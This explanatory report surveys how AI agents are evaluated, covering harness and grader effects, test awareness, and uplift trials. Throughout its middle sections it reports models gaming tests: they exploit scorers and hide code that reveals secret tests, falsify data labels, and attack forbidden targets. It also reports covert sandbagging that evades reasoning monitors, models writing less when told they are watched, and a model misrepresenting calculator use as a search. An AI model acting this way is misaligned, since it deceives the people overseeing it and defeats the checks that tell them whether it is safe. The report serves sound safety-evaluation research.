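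In one of their tasks, the underlying model could answer 97 per cent of a set of astronomy questions correctly on its own, but the specialist model available to the agents got only 67 per cent right. Almost every agent used the specialist anyway, and the agents' average accuracy was 69 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the underlying model would have expected the agents to be much more accurate.

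Other work on this side of the argument is based on less data. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, define trustworthiness as a property of the deployed system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails, and propose a framework for measuring it over a representative range of situations. Their first experiment reduced one agent's violation rate from 16.7 to 4.2 per cent, but it used only 24 scenarios, so violations fell from four to one. A larger test, in which the same fixes improved all 13 systems on 100 scenarios, is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the scenarios represent real use, which is the framework's main aim. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further, arguing that evaluators should study the model together with its users and institutions. Her empirical cases involve older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so her approach remains a proposal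 for agents.

The objection is that systems vary too much to compare. Five settings with three or four levels each produced 432 configurations, and real products differ in many more ways and change often. Anka Reuel has warned that a wider scope brings in more sources of variance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, likewise told NPR that results rarely show much beyond the specific settings of the test. An evaluator who tests one customer's configuration thoroughly may therefore learn little about another's.

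This is a good objection to ranking every product on one list, but it doesn't justify testing the model alone. An agent can't act without a harness, so a test with the Standard harness also measures a system, though not one that anyone sells. The choice of system should depend on the claim. A shared, simple harness suits comparisons between models, while a company that says its product is reliable should test that product as customers receive it. To test a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, evaluators need the strongest harness that an attacker could plausibly build.

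### Simulated users and model graders

Testing whole systems is expensive, so evaluators often replace people with language models. One model plays the customer, and another may grade the outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence on both uses, including a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Tests with them understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than speakers of Standard American English.

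A 9-point error could reverse many comparisons between products. Simple automatic graders can make larger errors. Caban also cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks.

For graders that use judgment, the usual check is how often they agree with a human expert. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose a model and an expert each pass 90 per cent of runs. Even if they marked at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore correct for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa:

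kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 90 per cent of runs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.44. A perfect grader would get 1, and a random one about 0.

Many researchers don't report any such figure. Caban found none in 26 of the 55 papers on agentic evaluation that he surveyed. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this isn't a rate for the whole field. His larger claim, that about 80 per cent use unsuitable measures of agreement or none, is shakier, since the share ranged from 61 to 84 per cent depending on who coded the papers. (Three of the four coders were language models.)

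Caban also proposes that the proportions of validity preserved at each stage of an evaluation multiply. If task design preserves 70 per cent of the valid signal, simulation 80 per cent and grading 75 per cent, 42 per cent is left. He presents this as a heuristic, and it should remain one, because he couldn't quantify the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he examined, and errors at different stages might partly cancel out.

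The audit of SWE-bench Pro offers a rare direct comparison between AI and human reviewers. The AI agents flagged 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers flagged 249. If the engineers' list included all 200, the agents missed about a fifth of the broken tasks the engineers found. The agents were weakest at spotting tests that let incomplete fixes pass. They named this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4 per cent for the engineers. This weakness matters because such faults make models look better than they are.

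### Which repairs help

Checking every task is the benchmark repair with the clearest evidence behind it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The old version had therefore ranked models fairly well but understated their ability. This matters for safety because developers need to know a model's actual level of ability to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. But one round of checking may not be enough. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repaired benchmark, and many faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each problem. New, privately written tasks would reduce contamination, and OpenAI now favours them despite the cost.

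Mathematicians can avoid some grading errors by having models write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each proof. But if a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a correct proof of the wrong statement would still pass. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problem statements in one such set, and it warns that these translations may contain errors.

Publishing the harness lets others find out what produced a score. Epoch prints the full prompt for FrontierMath, including the limit of one million tokens and the point at which the model must submit an answer. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with open-source code and publishes the results on public tasks. OpenAI could trace Sol's low score to two settings because it could examine the harness and the model's attempts.

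Repeated runs and confidence intervals account for chance variation in scores. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. If the other 46 per cent reflects real differences between configurations, averaging five runs would raise the share due to those differences to about 81 per cent. Even then, they found wide confidence intervals for individual configurations.

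Caban suggests a minimum agreement for graders of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for results that decide a deployment, on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. These thresholds are sensible, but he has no evidence that evaluations which meet them predict behaviour any better. The audits by OpenAI and Epoch show that repairs change scores, but they also don't compare the repaired scores with how the models performed in real work.

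## How do you test a system that recognises tests or cheats on them?

Correcting the tasks and publishing the harness make a test fairer, but they don't help if the agent takes a shortcut to the score or acts differently because it suspects it is being tested. Four such behaviours can spoil a result, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An agent exploits the scorer when it gets the score without doing the task, for instance by finding the file that holds the expected answer. This can usually be proved from the transcript, which records the actions the agent took to reach the answer. An agent can do this without suspecting that it is being tested. The same behaviour can occur in real use, such as when an agent switches off a failing check in a customer's code.

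Recognising a test is harder to observe than cheating on one. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which measures how often it brings the subject up, or ask it outright whether a scenario is real, which measures whether it can tell. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analysed both the propensity and the ability of four models to distinguish tests from real use.

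To show that a model behaves better because it recognised a test, evaluators have to compare its behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test. They also need evidence that a model could have done better before they can conclude that it underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Apollo Research looked for such evidence in GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it an incentive to answer questions wrongly, but its accuracy did not drop.

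A model's awareness that it is being tested does not prove either of these last two behaviours. In about 70 per cent of samples from another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for, so it could hardly have tailored its behaviour to the real purpose. OpenAI therefore separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it takes risks because it believes nothing is real.

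Sometimes a model both recognises a test and cheats on it. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of a post by Anthropic, describes two runs on a benchmark of 1,266 web research problems. In both, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and recovered the answers from its materials.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure its time horizon. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), Sol's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier risk assessment of four companies. METR worked under OpenAI's usual confidentiality and approval terms, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

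METR caught Sol cheating, by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

The evaluators then had to decide how to score those runs. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, and four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four cheat. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent (four out of six) if the evaluators discard the cheating runs. At 40 per cent its 50 per cent horizon would probably be below eight hours, and at the other two rates above. For Sol, the same choice gave these estimates:

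| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produces a figure far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop being informative. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

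The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of every model METR had measured.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, Sol's developer.

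OpenAI suggested that the cheating might stem from better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent. METR added that its own prompts and task wording can affect how often the model cheats. AISI's results support that caution. In its cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

### How often do models notice?

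In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But they also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

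By 2026, developers and outside evaluators routinely reported test awareness. The table combines results on Sol with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that followed Sol in September.

| Test | Model | Runs with awareness in written reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, July | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 43% | OpenAI |
| Apollo, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | OpenAI |
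| Apollo, September, extra high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| Apollo, September, extra high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| Apollo, September, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| AISI, safety research tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% | OpenAI |
| AISI, continuing sabotage already begun | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, replayed internal coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | OpenAI |
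| OpenAI, replayed internal coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | OpenAI |

Only rates from the same test are comparable. Apollo's results include two rates for GPT-5.5, 43 and 27.7 per cent, so the scenarios, checkpoint or reasoning effort can affect the rate as much as the choice of model.

All of these rates also depend on what the models wrote down. Sol's rate may have fallen to 16 per cent because it noticed fewer tests, or because it noticed just as many and mentioned fewer. Apollo said it could not tell which. OpenAI also found signs of evaluation awareness in 0.76 per cent of the original coding sessions, even though these were real work. In those cases, either the model wrongly believed it was being tested or the detector misread its reasoning.

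A good test result can be weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. The difference is too large to be chance, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if Astra believed the work was real. Apollo held that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised evaluations and Apollo had only three days for testing.

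### Replaying real work and planting clues

The most direct remedy is to use tasks from real use, which don't look like tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing real could break. An automated monitor graded the behaviour by severity. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

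The replays are fairly realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real ending from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. OpenAI can also check the method by simulating a model it has already released and comparing the results with real use. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Few other safety tests include such a comparison.

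The method still has weaknesses. Astra showed awareness in nearly one task in ten. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from customers' work. Even a sample this large can miss very rare behaviour. Neither model received a flag for acting on a broader harmful plan, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The monitor also judged behaviour partly from the models' written reasoning, so a model that revealed less there might receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

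Evaluators can vary the clues that suggest a task is a test and see how the model's behaviour changes. In a forum post, Ivanov cites an experiment that planted false labels in GPT-5's tasks. The model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous hacking abilities or named refusal as the desired behaviour, and it rarely mentioned the label's influence in its answer. This shows that such clues can change behaviour, but a label that names the desired behaviour is close to an instruction, so part of the effect may be ordinary compliance.

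Evaluators cannot run the opposite experiment cleanly, because they can remove only the clues they know about. As a rough substitute, OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either model had mentioned a test. In the remaining cases, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all cases. The models' stated awareness of tests therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though they might have recognised tests without saying so, and that could explain it.

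AISI also changed the instructions in a simulated hacking exercise. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not yet say whether this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

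### Reading reasoning and looking inside

An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it took the actions recorded in its transcript. This reasoning is especially valuable as evidence of sandbagging, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know better or meant to fail. METR assessed the leading companies' models in early 2026 and found that they relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work.

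In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that omits incriminating details, and it can do more without writing any. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve 50 per cent of mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol could do the same for problems that take 3.6 minutes. Contamination may have inflated the 30.9-minute figure. Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When AISI instructed the models to reason under an arbitrary constraint, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and Sol in 48 per cent.

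The effect on tests of sandbagging was severe. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading only the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

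These results measure ability, because the model was following instructions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave traces. Overt misconduct is also visible in the model's actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that had access to both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. But when Astra was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less, and a monitor with access only to the reasoning caught it less often. This is direct evidence that the model's behaviour changed in response to being told, because the researchers varied only the information Astra had about oversight.

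Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried about Astra's "looped" network, which can repeat internal computation before it writes anything. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and says it is still investigating the cause.

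Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. According to the law firm Akerman, one AI company found that patterns associated with strategic deception were active while its model hid evidence of misbehaviour. This is suggestive, but a pattern that researchers have labelled "deception" might also be active when a model is merely processing text about deception. To use the method as a test, researchers would need to know its error rates on cases where they can establish the truth independently.

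### When misbehaviour disappears

METR found Sol's conspicuous faults somewhat reassuring. Because OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and attempts at concealment, METR thought more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably be noticed too. It credited OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach models to conceal their intentions. But METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught them to avoid detection.

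When developers find misbehaviour, they train the model not to repeat it. If a model cheats in ten ways and the monitor detects eight, training that penalises those eight could teach the model to be honest or to use the two undetected ways instead, and its score would improve in both cases.

Astra fits the pattern METR had described. In OpenAI's hardest hacking tasks, Sol attacked an out-of-bounds decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Over the same period, awareness of being tested rose and monitorability fell. There is evidence that the improvement is real, since OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra's training was complete and did not train the model on decoys of this kind. However, Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general, and the model may still recognise new scenarios as tests.

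METR now recommends analysing whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. For example, evaluators could compare a model before and after it was trained against a particular fault, and check for related faults that the training signal could not detect. METR says a conventional test before release cannot answer this question, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

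## What do experiments with real users and real work show?

Testing an agent on its own can't show how much it helps the people who use it. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning the difference that access to an AI system makes to what people achieve. To measure it in a randomised trial, they assign participants at random to work with or without the system, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance in talent, experience and enthusiasm. If people chose for themselves, the keenest and most capable might pick the AI, making it look more useful than it is.

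The comparison group should have whatever people would use if the AI didn't exist, such as a search engine and instructional videos. Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they could try 20 measures and report the one that came out best. The trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Power depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed.

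Studies in real settings are rare. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on AI agents for social purposes such as disaster response and public health. Only 28 (25 per cent) reported a real-world deployment or even a small-scale test. The review covers only one area of research, and it may have missed some tests because it classified papers by title and abstract. The share with a controlled trial is presumably smaller still, since a deployment doesn't need a comparison group.

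### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with potentially dangerous biology took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Staff gave no technical guidance to either group, and those who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

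The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result does not rule out uplift from the models, because the interval runs from a cut of three quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. With only nine successes in total, a few participants could change the ratio substantially. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have been 1.2.

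The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 90 per cent power, is

n = 8.57 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)^2

where p1 and p2 are the two success rates. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the number the researchers recruited. But if the rate without AI is 6.6 per cent and AI doubles it, the formula gives about 350 per group. Hong and colleagues themselves estimate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

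Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. Still, the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large uplift, such as fivefold, for beginners like these using mid-2025 models.

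The study is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which makes the tasks easier than a real project. But participants could use the models only during study hours, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People with more practice might have got more help from the same models.

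### What developers believe and what the clock shows

The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the measurements. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped. To judge uplift, they had to guess how they would have done in the other group.

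A 2025 METR trial with 16 experienced software developers showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. METR randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). On average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points, so they must have believed they were about 20 per cent faster.

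That result is now dated, since it concerns the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, they took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no change, so neither estimate is clear evidence of a speed-up.

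METR doesn't trust these estimates either, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three and makes no difference to the other seven. AI would save 15 per cent of the developer's time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

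An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a 6 per cent speed-up overall but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI therefore seems to help most on the tasks that people are most likely to hold back. METR thinks its own figures are probably a lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

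The refusals show that developers expect a lot from AI, but their expectations were badly wrong in early 2025. The same caution applies to surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in February to April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Value rose less than speed because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the chart adds little to the project.

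Looking back, the respondents estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Most of them had not been in that trial, and they were answering a different question, so both results could be right. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see public results of the work in only two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

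### Writing code and shipping software

Researchers can avoid the refusals by observing people at work instead of assigning them to groups. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

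The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This removes the effect of anything that raises everyone's output, such as a new company policy. Their preferred estimate of the gain is a 1.46-fold increase in output. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

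These developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and productive people may use it more. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The company placed no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

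The extra code had to be reviewed, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers had no data on slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects, with a median gap in human review of 8.1 percentage points between AI and other pull requests, although the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

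A merged pull request is still not a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The combined effect of autocomplete and two generations of agents was large for code and much smaller for finished software:

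| Output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, but the data can't separate these explanations.

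The economists attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace any of the other. As a simplified example, take a single stage that depends equally on code C and human effort H, with both set to 1 before AI. Its output is then

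(0.5 × C^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows why a count of code says little about finished work. (Kwa (2026) nevertheless infers from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that its researchers' effective output more than doubled, an estimate that others at METR dispute.)

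Pull requests come in the middle of this chain, so the 1.46 in He and colleagues' study is a gain in intermediate output. They found that the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target. But they didn't measure what the code achieved.

### Agents as researchers

Writing code is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate funds for computing. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and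 colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing setups. They failed at judgment, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a forecast on this point had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same design. Both spent less than half their model budget.

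The sample is tiny, and the graders had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions themselves, and they had co-written the evaluation. But the faults were obvious. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness reproduced nearly all the same failures.

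A more important limit is that the study had no human comparison group. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. The study is good evidence that these agents could not produce a publishable paper in that time, but it doesn't show how far they were behind a person with the same deadline. The agents also worked almost alone, so the study isn't an uplift trial. A researcher who corrected their choices every morning might have got much more out of them.

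### Trials that finish too late

Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and published the results about six months later. Participants got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. If time horizons on software tasks double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, they grow about 2.6-fold in six months. That growth shows how quickly the models in a trial can fall behind, although it doesn't measure how much they help in a laboratory.

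A trial that finds substantial uplift remains a useful warning despite the delay, because newer models with the same safeguards probably provide at least as much. But evidence that uplift is small becomes outdated as newer models replace the ones tested, so the upper limit of 2.6 from the biology trial doesn't apply to the models of late 2026.

One remedy is a rolling trial, in which researchers keep the tasks and laboratory in place, recruit participants continuously and switch to each new model as it appears. This would save the months of preparation, but each model would still need enough participants of its own. At the success rates in the biology trial, that means 350 people per group, which is hardly realistic. Researchers could get more information from fewer people by recording how many steps each participant completes. They would also have to keep recruiting a comparison group, because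 beginners' skills and the internet change from year to year.

Rolling trials don't solve the problem of refusal, which will probably get worse as people become used to AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay for future trials, and fixed tasks that developers can't hold back. Fixed tasks seem better for repeated measurements, even though they are less like the developers' own work. Shadow evaluations are easier to repeat, since each needs only a new unpublished paper, a few thousand dollars and several days of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them with newer models.

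The other remedy is to use easier measures between trials. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies survey their staff and run capability tests, which are fairly easy, and note that randomised comparisons take much more effort. METR has also tried to estimate time savings from the transcripts of coding agents. These easier measures can produce a figure within weeks, but it has to be compared with a trial to know how far to trust it. Expert forecasts show how wrong an unchecked estimate can be. For the three core biology tasks, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, far above the actual rates in both groups.

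Calibrating a survey means asking the participants in a trial how much AI helped them and comparing their answers with the measured effect. METR knows of only one study that has done this for the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial with 16 developers. One trial isn't enough to tell whether its error of 40 percentage points is typical, or whether the error shrinks as people gain experience with AI. Adding the same few questions to every new trial would take little effort, and after several trials researchers would know whether they can correct survey answers reliably.

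## How can agents be evaluated while they are in use?

Trials with real users take months, but agents in use leave records every day. Developers and the companies that deploy agents can use those records to test a new model on past tasks. They can then run it on live tasks without letting it act, release it to a small share of users, and monitor it once everyone has it. The evidence becomes more realistic at each stage, but mistakes can also do more harm.

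### Replaying past tasks

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Sol on employees' past coding tasks was a replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly on ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used a model to grade the new model's replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

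Written test questions can't show how often a fault will occur, because nobody knows how often users will ask similar questions. Replaying real conversations can provide an estimate, because each kind of task appears about as often as it does in real use. Replayed conversations also look like real use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of runs from conventional evaluations.

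The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a fault changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI expects it can reduce.

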